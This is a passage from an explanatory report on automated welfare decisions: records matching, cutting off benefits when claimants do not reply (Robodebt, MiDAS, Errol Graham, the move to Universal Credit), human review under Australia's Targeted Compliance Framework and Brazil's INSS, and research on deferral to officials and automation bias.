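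The ruling decided only that TennCare was liable. In September 2024, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not yet final and could not be appealed. According to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the claimants, the court then ordered the two sides to mediate, with a hearing on remedies if mediation failed. In late 2025, the Center still listed mediation as the latest step, and no final remedy appears to have followed.

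### The work requirements due in January 2027

From 1 January 2027 at the latest, states will have to check more than income, because many adults aged 19 to 64 on Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity. The requirement mainly covers the group that states added under the Affordable Care Act, whose income limit is $22,025 for a single person in 2026, according to Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). It applies in 44 states, according to KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Tennessee is included because of a special programme there.

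The exempt groups include pregnant women, certain carers, veterans with a total disability rating and people who are "medically frail" (Franco, 2026). Congress defined frailty to include people who are blind or disabled, or who have a substance use disorder, a disabling mental disorder, a disability that significantly limits daily activities, or a serious or complex medical condition. CMS has read this narrowly, saying that the phrase "connotes diminished functional capacity" (quoted in Ballotpedia, 2026), which the state must judge against the demands of meeting the work requirement. A diagnosis alone will usually not be enough.

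That reading makes checking the state's own records much less useful. Under the statute, states must use reliable information they already have, such as payroll data and records of the care Medicaid has paid for, and avoid asking the person where possible. Payment records can show that someone takes medication for schizophrenia, but they rarely show whether that person could manage 80 hours of work. New applicants and people too ill to see a doctor may have no such records. With a narrower exemption, more people will have to prove that they qualify.

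When a state rechecks at the next renewal whether a person is medically frail, it must look for proof in its own records and ask for documents only if that fails, according to NASDDDS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals*. If the state can't confirm that someone has met the community engagement requirement or is exempt, it must send a notice and allow 30 calendar days for a reply, under CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). The notice must explain how to show compliance or an exemption, and how to reapply.

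CMS expects the Medicaid work requirement to reduce enrolment by about 2.3 million people in the 2027 financial year, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. The estimate isn't broken down to show how many of them will be exempt people who failed to prove their exemption. CMS accepts that earlier schemes depended on whether people knew about the rules and could reach the reporting system.

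There are few early results. Georgia has had a work requirement since July 2023, but it applies to new applicants, so it deters people from joining more than it removes them. After two years the program covered fewer than 10,000 people, far below the state's forecasts. Nebraska became the first state to apply the new federal requirement on 1 May 2026, according to NTD's *CMS Releases Medicaid Work Requirement Guidance for States*. Judging Nebraska's records checks would require the state to report how many people it excused without contacting them and how many of the people it removed were actually exempt.

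### Questions the form never asks

An authority that spares people questions can also leave out ones it should ask. Private renters under 35 who claim Universal Credit normally get help with rent only at the rate for a room in a shared home. People on certain disability benefits are exempt and can get the higher rate for a one-bedroom home, as can those who have spent at least three months in homeless accommodation while receiving specific support.

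Ekklesia reports that the online claim has no question about either exemption, so claimants have to know the rule and raise it themselves. It has no question about backdating either, although someone whose disability delayed the claim may be entitled to up to a month's extra money. CPAG argues that these omissions breach the duty to make reasonable enquiries. *Kerr* supports that argument, since the Northern Irish form in that case also left out the relevant question.

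The two housing exemptions need different remedies. DWP pays most of the disability benefits itself, so it could search its own records and apply that exemption without asking. It is unlikely to have reliable records of hostel stays, so it has to ask about those. The question can be short, and only renters under 35 need to see it.

### Wrong matches and privacy

When an authority asks people for less information, it relies more on records that may be out of date or belong to someone else. Suppose 10,000 people are due to have their cover renewed, and 9,000 of them still qualify. If the authority sends everyone a form, stops cover for those who don't reply, and gets no reply from 10 per cent of the 9,000, then 900 people lose cover wrongly. Now suppose the authority checks its records first. It can confirm that 6,000 of the 9,000 still qualify, but out-of-date records also lead it to renew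 200 people who don't. If the remaining 3,000 return forms at the same rate, 300 lose cover wrongly. Checking records first therefore prevents 600 wrongful losses but causes 200 wrongful renewals.

The gain is smaller if people with complicated lives are both harder to confirm from records and less likely to reply. If 20 per cent of the 3,000 don't return the form, they make up 600 of the original 900, and the check helps only the other 300. The check is still worthwhile if a wrongful stop is roughly ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, but the authority would have to find another way to help the 600.

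Systems need to be more careful with records that count against the person. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, cites the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which bars agencies from cutting off benefits because of a computer match until they have verified it and let the person respond. The Act governs matches that use federal records. TennCare adopted a similar precaution in 2020, when it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that someone had lost SSI before it acted on the data.

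A system can safely renew a benefit based on a records match alone, but a match suggesting that the person no longer qualifies should only prompt further checks. People also need a way to correct the record. Andrea Riley found that her disabled son's address was wrong in TennCare's online account, but she couldn't change it there because the site referred her to the Social Security Administration.

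Searching existing records can also harm privacy, because even an accurate search can use information in ways people never expected. In July 2026 a Tennessee court temporarily stopped the state's health department from reporting certain children in a programme for children with special health needs to the state's immigration enforcement division. The Tennessee Justice Center's *Court Enters Agreed Temporary Injunction Protecting Children with Severe Disabilities* (2026) explains that three doctors brought the case and that both sides agreed to the order, which applies while the case continues. Parents who fear such transfers may keep their children away from care, leaving the authority with no record to search.

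The limits that suit care flags, such as keeping them away from fraud teams, also suit the results of a records search. Searching payroll and benefit records is fairly easy to justify under those limits. Searching medical records is harder to justify, and some people would rather answer a question than have an official read about their treatment. Mr A might well prefer a phone call, and the authority could ask for his preference while he is well enough to choose.

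## What should follow when the person does not answer?

Phoning Mr A doesn't help him if the authority stops his payment when he fails to pick up. People who are in hospital, severely depressed or afraid of official post are among the least likely to reply, so they are among the most likely to be harmed when an organisation counts silence against them. Systems in Australia and Michigan automatically penalised people who didn't reply, and both produced wrong debts on a very large scale.

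### How Robodebt treated people who did not reply

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Income averaging was the wrong rule, but it took effect only when someone didn't reply, accepted the tax office's figure, or replied without explaining the discrepancy. The Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 described the process in passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*:

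1. The Department of Human Services compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office for a whole year with the earnings the person had declared while on benefit.
2. If the figures differed, it told the person to go online and explain.
3. If no satisfactory explanation arrived, the program divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights under review.
4. In any fortnight where the averaged amount was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, it recorded an overpayment. The total became a debt, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.
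5. The department deducted the debt from current benefits. Former claimants had to agree to repay it, and could face debt collectors or lose a tax refund if they did not respond.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year and claims no benefit, then gives up work and lives on benefit for the other 13 fortnights. If the employer's return covers the whole year, averaging gives earnings of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program will calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The penalty adds A$260. With payslips, the student would owe nothing, because all the earnings came before the benefit began.

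Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, dealt with the person and used legal powers to get information from employers. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year, and used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the department wanted as little staff involvement as possible. In January 2017 a whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence the person or employer had already provided.

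When the Commonwealth Ombudsman questioned averaging again in 2018, officials replied that it was the best available evidence and that they used it only where the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information. But nobody can tell from someone's failure to reply what they earned in a particular fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded the payslips and bank statements itself. The Commission thought it unreasonable to make people prove their earnings from as long as five years earlier when nobody had given them any reason to expect it.

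Replying did not always help either. In Senate committee evidence quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), a shift worker said the benefits office had advised them to guess their earnings each fortnight, then raised a huge debt against them. The worker said that sending in some payslips changed nothing.

The department had a clear warning from its own pilot. The Commission found that if the full scheme produced the same results as the pilot, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Senior staff concentrated on the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

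In November 2019 the government conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaged income alone could not establish her debt, and it stopped raising debts solely on that basis. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, somewhat more than the total in Dent's account, and wrote off A$1.751 billion. The Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Their deaths did not lead either responsible department to review the scheme as a whole.

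### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than the Australian department, because its software treated a missing reply as proof of dishonesty. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared unemployment claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in.

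People who received the questionnaire had ten days to reply. If they missed the deadline, the software issued a finding of fraud without any official considering the case. Some answers could produce the same result. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud means knowingly giving false information. An unopened message can't show what the person knew, and the discrepancy might have come from an employer's mistake.

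In 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It concluded that about 34,000 of the 40,195 fully automated findings, or 85 per cent, were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93 per cent. Of the 22,589 findings made with some human involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. After years of litigation, the state agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

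### Errol Graham's missed assessment

British law on Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) also requires a finding against claimants who fail without good cause to attend a medical examination. DWP must treat them as not having limited capability for work, under a rule quoted in a judgment published by The National Archives. That normally ends the benefit. But officials must consider why the person didn't attend, and regulation 24 of *The Employment and Support Allowance Regulations 2008* (2008) requires them to take into account the claimant's state of health at the time and the nature of any disability.

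Errol Graham had received benefits since 2003 and had long-term depression. In 2017 DWP reviewed his ESA, and he missed a face-to-face assessment and did not respond to letters or phone calls. DWP's safeguarding team visited his flat in Nottingham twice, but he didn't answer the door. In October 2017 DWP ended his ESA. His housing benefit depended on it, so the council stopped that as well, and his landlord eventually began to evict him for rent arrears. On 20 June 2018 bailiffs broke down the door and found the body of Graham, who had starved to death aged 57.

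In *Errol Graham*, Wyatt (2021) quotes a letter that Graham wrote but never sent. It reads, "I dread any mail coming, frightened of what it might be." Graham also said that he found it hard to leave the house on bad days and did not want to talk to anyone.

The accounts differ on what DWP did about Errol Graham's GP. Disability News Service's *Errol Graham legal challenge exposes years of DWP dishonesty and broken promises* reported that officials had failed to seek further medical evidence. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects claim Work and Pensions Secretary acted unlawfully*, the High Court found that DWP had tried to contact Graham through his doctor, who had not seen him for four years. The coroner thought that DWP could have asked the GP for more detail. Graham received two visits because DWP's records marked him as vulnerable, but its standard procedure still allowed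 it to stop a vulnerable claimant's benefit if both visits failed.

Alison Turner, the partner of Graham's son, challenged both the decision and the policy in *R (Turner) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021). Her lawyers argued that someone too ill to reply is also likely to be too ill to prove good cause for not replying. They said that regulation 24 and the equality duty together required DWP to inquire into the claimant's health, and to contact outside people and organisations where necessary. *Court case regarding Errol Graham to be heard* (2021), a statement from her solicitors, Leigh Day, calls this a "rigorous duty", partly because stopping the benefit could kill someone.

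Mr Justice Bourne dismissed the claim. According to Benefits and Work's *Errol Graham case fails*, he accepted that DWP had to make the necessary inquiries into whether illness or disability gave the claimant good cause. But he held that the policy could lawfully place the burden of proof on the claimant, because it also told officials what inquiries to make before applying it. He thought the system, with 1.9 million ESA claimants, would be unworkable if DWP carried the burden. He was also satisfied that DWP had paid due regard to equality for disabled people.

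In Graham's own case, the judge applied the *Tameside* test, under which a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Officials had tried several times to reach him, and neither the law nor the policy required any further specific step. They didn't know that he had been in hospital with mental health problems in 2015, or how isolated he had become since. The Equality and Human Rights Commission wanted to argue that the policy also had to protect claimants from treatment that breached their human rights, but the judge considered this outside the scope of the claim.

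Under the ruling, the number of attempts an authority makes counts in its favour, even if they reveal very little. Apart from the approach to the GP, every step DWP took depended on Graham responding. After two unanswered visits, officials knew little more about his health than they had after the first unanswered letter. Graham had long-term depression and had stopped seeing his doctor and answering his door. That might have seemed a reason to look further, but the court did not have to decide what the best response would have been.

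Courts have been firmer when DWP didn't ask at all. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against guidance that let officials order deductions from benefits to pay claimants' debts without inviting the claimants' views, according to ICLR, the law reporting body. Together with *Turner*, this suggests that an authority must usually ask but has much more freedom once it has asked and received no reply.

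### What DWP changed afterwards

At the inquest in June 2019, the coroner called for a policy of bringing together all the evidence staff could reasonably gather before a benefit was stopped. DWP promised a review that would report that autumn, but did not issue revised guidance until 20 July 2020, after Turner had started legal proceedings.

Staff must now visit again before ending a vulnerable person's claim, and refer the case to a conference if the visit fails. They must also consider contacting relatives or other agencies. The judge called this a "significant improvement", although he couldn't say whether it would have saved Graham.

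In Rightsnet's *Benefit Safeguards*, a discussion among benefits advisers, one contributor found no guidance in the new procedure on what officials should do if a case conference leaves a safeguarding concern unresolved, and concluded that DWP would go on to stop the benefit. According to the same thread, DWP told an MP in February 2021 that it couldn't readily provide figures on how many of the people whose claims it had closed for failing to attend or take part were known to be vulnerable.

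### Closures during the move to Universal Credit

DWP applied a similar default to far more people when it moved claimants from older benefits to Universal Credit. It sent each household a letter with a deadline, normally three months away, to claim Universal Credit. If no claim arrived, the system automatically ended the old benefit, according to Polish Express' *356 tysięcy osób ma wstrzymane świadczenia*. People could get more time only if they asked for it.

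By about autumn 2024, 318,000 people, or 27 per cent of those due to move, had lost an older benefit without making a new claim, according to *Beneath the Trends* (2025), a paper deposited in Parliament. The total had passed 356,000 by February 2026. These figures include people who had found work or thought they no longer qualified, so they don't measure how many were wrongly left without money.

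Fewer ESA claimants dropped out. Benefits and Work's *17,000 ESA claimants fail UC migration, so far* put the failure rate at 3 per cent up to the end of May 2025. Polish Express reported that 22,870 of almost 880,000 had not moved to UC by May 2026. But people on ESA have already shown that illness limits their ability to work, so more of those who dropped out may have been unable to reply.

The 1,640 closures for "non-engagement" that Disability News Service uncovered in 2026 seem to have happened at a later stage. DWP closed 1,250 of them before the first Universal Credit payment because the person had missed a meeting. In the other 390, the person had not accepted a claimant commitment. Most or all of these people must therefore have started a claim, so they had replied at least once.

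DWP also had reason, from its own records, to expect difficulty. Of the 1,640 people, 900 had qualified for extra support, which can include more phone calls and home visits, and even more had asked for reasonable adjustments. DWP had referred 320 people to specialist coaches for complex cases. It closed another 760 cases involving people who had previously received only housing benefit, 240 of whom had asked for adjustments.

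DWP says it tries to contact the claimant or a representative before closing a case, and considers possible barriers and particular needs. The published figures show that cases were still closed despite DWP's support, and that some ended as "non-engagement" even after a request for adjustments. They don't show what staff did in each case or how many people later claimed successfully.

The support seemed to work on a small scale. DWP's *Move to UC insight* reports that in a summer 2024 trial, every ESA household either made a claim or was still getting help, and DWP closed no award without a new claim. The trial covered only a few households and the first stage, so it gives little idea of how many people would later miss a meeting.

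Benefits and Work argues that fewer people might have lost their benefit if DWP had transferred them automatically. Many people would then not have needed to reply. Some transfers would have been difficult, because the two benefits have different rules and DWP would not have held every fact it needed, but DWP could have kept paying people while it asked for the missing information.

### Replies that nobody had processed

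In New Zealand in 2026, some people lost payments even though they had replied. A new law required people on certain benefits, including the Supported Living Payment for people with a serious health condition or disability, to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development used automated systems to send reminders. It had expected more people to reply online, and the volume of paper forms overwhelmed its staff.

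The Otago Daily Times reported that some benefits stopped while the replies were waiting to be processed. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had told Parliament the week before that he was confident this had not happened. The social development minister, Louise Upston, at first denied that any main benefits had been wrongly cut, then said that delays had "possibly" led to cuts. The ministry apologised and repaid the money. It couldn't say how many people had lost payments, or for how long, because the information was in individual files.

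A program that checks only for a processed form treats people whose replies the authority hasn't opened the same as people who never replied. The ministry could have delayed every suspension until staff had processed all the post received by the deadline. Sending more reminders would have made the backlog worse.

### What an authority can do after silence

Stopping the payment is the easiest default to automate, but a late reply may not undo the harm. Polish Express reports that people who claim Universal Credit after their old benefit has ended receive no money for the gap.

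A hold avoids that gap. In 2026 DWP allowed one for ESA claimants who needed an appointee to manage their claim. Its ministerial statement, published by UK Parliament, promised them extra time until someone took on the role, and a later closure date "when it is safe to do so". CPAG's *Income-related ESA* explains that the rules abolishing the benefit contain an exception for this group. The exception is sensible, but it covers only people identified as needing an appointee. It might not cover Mr A if he manages his own affairs well when he is not acutely ill.

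Reducing a payment does less harm than withholding all of it, but someone with no savings may not be able to live on part of a benefit. It would be safer to continue the payments that prevent the worst harm. Ending Graham's ESA also ended the benefit that paid his rent, and the arrears led to his eviction. If the council had been able to keep paying his rent while officials looked for him, he would still have been short of money for food, but he might have kept his home.

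Visits can reach people who don't open letters or pick up the phone, but staff need a next step for when nobody answers the door. The coroner in Graham's case noted that DWP staff had no guidance on what to do after a failed visit. Staff could contact the landlord or ask the police to check on the person. Graham's landlord was trying to recover his rent, so it had its own reasons to contact him.

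A doctor or relative may know why someone has gone quiet. Graham's son and Alison Turner had left supplies at his flat in 2015, although he wouldn't meet them. But the claimant may be avoiding that relative, and even a phone call can reveal to the relative that someone claims benefits. An authority can avoid much of this problem by asking people in advance whom to contact if they stop replying, and contacting that person first.

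The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended deciding some of this before a system starts sending letters. Services Australia, the department's successor, should record circumstances that affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, and document how it will treat the vulnerable groups that each check may affect. It should not let a vulnerability flag expire automatically, and staff should contact the person before removing one. If Mr A's flag expired, his silence would again get no special treatment.

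### The case for an end point

Authorities have good reasons not to keep paying people indefinitely when they don't reply. Some have moved abroad, started work or died, and someone who knows they no longer qualify has an obvious reason not to reply. If payments always continued without a reply, more people would learn to ignore the letters, including some committing fraud.

The cost can also be large. If DWP had paid £400 a month for three more months to each of the 22,870 people who had not moved from ESA, it would have spent about £27 million, some of it on people who no longer needed the money. In the calculation for Mr A, continuing to pay after an unanswered call was the better choice when a wrongful payment cost 10 units, but it stops being better at about 15. If 10 units represent six months of payments, continuing to pay without getting new information stops being worthwhile after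 about nine months.

Taxpayers also pay when authorities don't check at all. LBC's *Sickness benefits 'being paid to almost two million people'* reported a Times investigation, which found that 1.8 million of the 2.5 million people due for reassessment on the higher Universal Credit sickness payment were still waiting. They receive up to £430 a month each, or billions of pounds a year in total. Nobody knows how many would still qualify. DWP said it had prioritised new claimants and people who had reported a change.

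Those figures support more frequent checks, but they also show that DWP already lets payments continue unchecked for years when it is short of assessors. It is hard to see why a claimant's silence should end payment within weeks.

A rule for when to stop seeking a reply is easier to justify if it depends on what the authority has found out, and not just on how many times it has tried to make contact. Payments could stop as soon as reliable records show that the person has died or is earning too much to qualify. In other cases, the authority could keep paying and trying to make contact until someone has spoken to the claimant or to a person who knows them, up to a fixed limit. If it reaches the limit without learning anything, it could suspend the award instead of closing it, so that a late reply restores the payments with arrears. Suspension would still have left Graham without money for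 food, so staff would also have to ask the police or social services to check on anyone they believed to be ill.

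## Does sending the case to a human official help?

If nobody can reach Mr A, his case may go to an official. Several laws on automated decisions use human review as a safeguard. That review protects him only if the official can get information the software lacks and act on it. In Australia, officials spoke to job seekers before their payments ended, but the computer still determined the result.

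### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since 2018, most unemployed Australians on benefits have had to complete tasks such as job applications and appointments under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, Services Australia pays the benefits, and outside employment services called providers supervise most job seekers. A provider can record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can manage the tasks. Anyone it considers capable enters a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks and the third ends the payment. The person then has to wait four weeks and claim again.

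Until April 2022, an official had to cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was right in that person's circumstances. The government gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the computer system. An official still decided whether the person had an excuse, and the system cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded a failure. Officials never considered whether to cancel, and the software gave them no opportunity to. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

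These cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Some outlets printed 9,642 because they read the mark for footnote 2 as a digit. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision after DEWR had paused the first kind of cancellation, bringing the total to the 1,009 given in Information Age. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) adds that 24 per cent of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. First Nations people made up 46 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of the people using the same employment services.

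DEWR had intended the new wording to support existing practice, so it saw no need to change anything. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the bill as "critically important", but it raised no further concerns once DEWR said that nothing would change. Later quality checks were unlikely to find the error, because both agencies believed the automatic cancellations complied with the law.

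Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused them in September, but concluded that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft, and that by waiting it had left job seekers to bear the risk.

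A pause in March would have cost little. There were 985 cancellations in 27 months, about 36 a month, so an earlier pause would have protected roughly 150 people. DEWR later repaid an average of about A$1,450 each, so the total for those 150 people would have been a little over A$200,000.

The 2022 law also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards on matters such as natural justice, bias and accessibility. DEWR drafted one but put it aside in 2023 to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the safeguards and revised them later. DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines* invited comments on a new draft between 31 August and 28 September 2026, and DEWR aims to bring it into force in 2027.

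### Compensation and the restart

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964. It paid only people it thought would have kept their benefit if an official had used the discretion properly. Anyone it turned down could send more information, sometimes about events three years earlier. The Ombudsman thought this unfair, since the agencies had made the mistake.

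A wider scheme began sending invitations in October 2026. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists two groups of cancellations. The first is cancellations for refusing or losing a job between April 2022 and December 2025, where officials may not have used their discretion. The second is cancellations since December 2020 for failing to get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension, which the software generally made too early. The list doesn't include the cancellations that affected the 964 people.

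Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point (2026). DEWR is emailing the people it considers most likely to qualify. They must then apply, even if they lost their payment because they hadn't responded in time. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, but people need evidence for other losses above A$250.

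DEWR resumed the four-week cancellations on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work. Cancellations for a third failure remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once safeguards for human decision-making are in place. Five advocacy groups objected to the October restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says that people seeking help with unfair penalties routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's phone line.

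### What officials learned by talking to people

Officials couldn't stop a cancellation after recording a failure, but they could decide not to record the failure. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the penalty zone. Its officials rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. From July 2022, the most common reasons for rejection were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do, at 21 per cent each. In 7 per cent of the rejected cases there had been no failure, for example because nobody had properly notified the person.

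Officials found even more problems when they assessed whether job seekers could manage their tasks. From July to September 2024 they did 3,820 of these assessments and found 51 per cent of the job seekers not capable. In about 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was that the person had disclosed something new, which a review of the file alone could not have found.

Human staff at the provider had already looked at these people's cases but had often recorded very little. The Ombudsman found the background notes minimal and generic. In the cases the office examined, the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves. Mr A might tell a stranger on the phone very little, so an official would need better notes to help him.

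The conversation also came after payment had stopped, because the system suspends payment as soon as someone in the penalty zone fails a requirement. Other job seekers have five business days to give a reason or get back in touch before their payments are suspended. Many of the people whose 4,900 failures were rejected therefore probably had their payments suspended despite having a good excuse. The Ombudsman recommended that agencies ideally give people in the penalty zone the same five days.

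### Brazil's automatic refusals

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) processed 2.2 million applications automatically in 2023, 70 per cent more than in the previous year, according to Anota Manaus. The federal audit court, the TCU, found that 13.20 per cent of manual refusals in 2023 were wrong, slightly more than the 10.94 per cent of automatic refusals from January to May 2024. Imenes (2025) adds these percentages to get at least 24.14 per cent, but they are shares of different groups, so the combined rate must lie between them.

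The software probably handles simpler cases, so the figures don't prove that it decides better than officials. The court also found inconsistencies that could lead to a wrong refusal in a further 28.64 per cent of cases. But the officials' error rate is high enough to cast doubt on whether passing a case to a human is a safeguard in itself.

INSS's internal auditors examined 261 automatic refusals. In 110 of them, or 42 per cent, the software had relied on answers that conflicted with documents the person had attached or with the national register of work and contributions. The auditors blamed poor communication about what the application form was asking for. The conflict should have prompted the institute to ask the person which version was right. The audit figures don't show whether the software had asked, or how many of the 110 people qualified.

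Asking for more information may not be enough if people have too little time to reply. Brazil's comptroller general, the CGU, recommended that INSS review how long it waits before refusing people who haven't met a request, and reassess the automatic rules that put applicants' rights at risk.

### Learning to defer

An authority needs some way to decide which cases officials should see. Under the reject rule, a model abstains when its expected loss is greater than a fixed loss for abstaining. Learning to defer replaces that fixed figure with an estimate of how well an official would handle the particular case. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the name in 2018. A simple version for benefits would work like this:

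1. Collect past cases that show the facts on file, what an official decided and what the right answer was.
2. Train a model to predict the right answer, and estimate from the same cases how often officials make each kind of mistake with similar people.
3. For a new case, calculate the expected loss if the system decides, and the expected loss if an official decides, including the cost of the official's time.
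4. Send the case to the official if that loss is lower.

More advanced versions carry out the second step and choose who decides at the same time. The model can then focus on the cases it will keep, because its mistakes on the others do no harm.

The calculation for Mr A depends on what the official does. The table uses the same invented losses as before, a 0.08 chance that he is entitled, and an assumed 1 unit of staff time per review.

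| Who decides | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The system, which stops the payment | 0.08 × 100 | 8.0 |
| An official who reads the file, and wrongly stops 70 per cent of entitled people and wrongly pays 10 per cent of the others | 1 + (0.08 × 0.7 × 100) + (0.92 × 0.1 × 10) | 7.52 |
| An official who nearly always agrees with the system, and wrongly stops 90 per cent of entitled people and wrongly pays 2 per cent of the others | 1 + (0.08 × 0.9 × 100) + (0.92 × 0.02 × 10) | 8.38 |
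| An official who phones, and pays on if nobody answers | 1 + 1 + (0.92 × 0.4 × 10) | 5.68 |

Sending the case to a human official barely helps if the official only rereads the file. If the official mostly agrees with the system, it makes things worse, because the authority pays for a review that rarely changes the decision. The review is worthwhile when the official phones for more information.

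Learning to defer can also refer cases to an official when the model is confident. In the earlier example, 10,000 people had missed a deadline, 100 of them were in hospital, and the model had no data on hospital stays. If past officials had checked hospital records, the training data would show that they made fewer mistakes with this group. On the earlier figures, these checks would reduce the total loss by 8,900 units before staff costs, so referring all 10,000 cases would be worthwhile if each review cost less than 0.89 units.

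Like active feature acquisition, the method needs past cases with known answers. It also assumes that officials will keep making mistakes at the same rate. If the system sends them twice as many cases, they will have half as long for each, and estimates made when they had fewer cases will be too optimistic.

### Do people correct wrong recommendations?

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with what looked like advice from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong for 12 of the mammograms. When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got only 20 per cent right, and the most experienced got less than half right. The radiologists were doing their normal work,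 but in a test with no patients at risk.

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the radiologists. They answer calls about possible abuse and use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had information from the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image and the advice.

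A study of American judges deciding on bail also suggests that extra information matters. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in 2023 that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

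In three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. This pattern did not appear in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers thought the scandal had made the officials more alert to discrimination.

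None of these studies tested officials who were about to stop a disabled person's benefit. They do suggest that an official who sees only the system's recommendation and the file it was based on will miss many of the system's mistakes.

### Which groups abstention helps least

When a model abstains on uncertain cases, its accuracy on the remaining cases usually rises, but not necessarily for every group. In 2021 Erik Jones and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets. Abstaining consistently widened the accuracy gaps between some groups, and sometimes made the model less accurate for the group for which it was already least accurate.

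This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. Suppose it assesses 9,000 people with common conditions and 1,000 with rare ones:

| | Common conditions | Rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides every case | 900 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 90 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Cases on which it abstains | 1,000, including 600 errors | 200, including 40 errors |
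| Errors in the cases it still decides | 300 of 8,000 | 260 of 800 |
| New accuracy | 96.25 per cent | 67.5 per cent |

Overall accuracy rises from 88 to almost 94 per cent, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to almost 29. An authority that published only overall accuracy would report a success and leave out the wider gap. The model also refers 20 per cent of people with rare conditions for manual review, compared with 11 per cent of the others, so people with rare conditions are delayed more often.

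### Whether to show an uncertain prediction

Sargeant and colleagues compare two designs under UK law for sending uncertain cases to an official. In selective abstention, the software withholds the uncertain prediction and the official decides unaided. In selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

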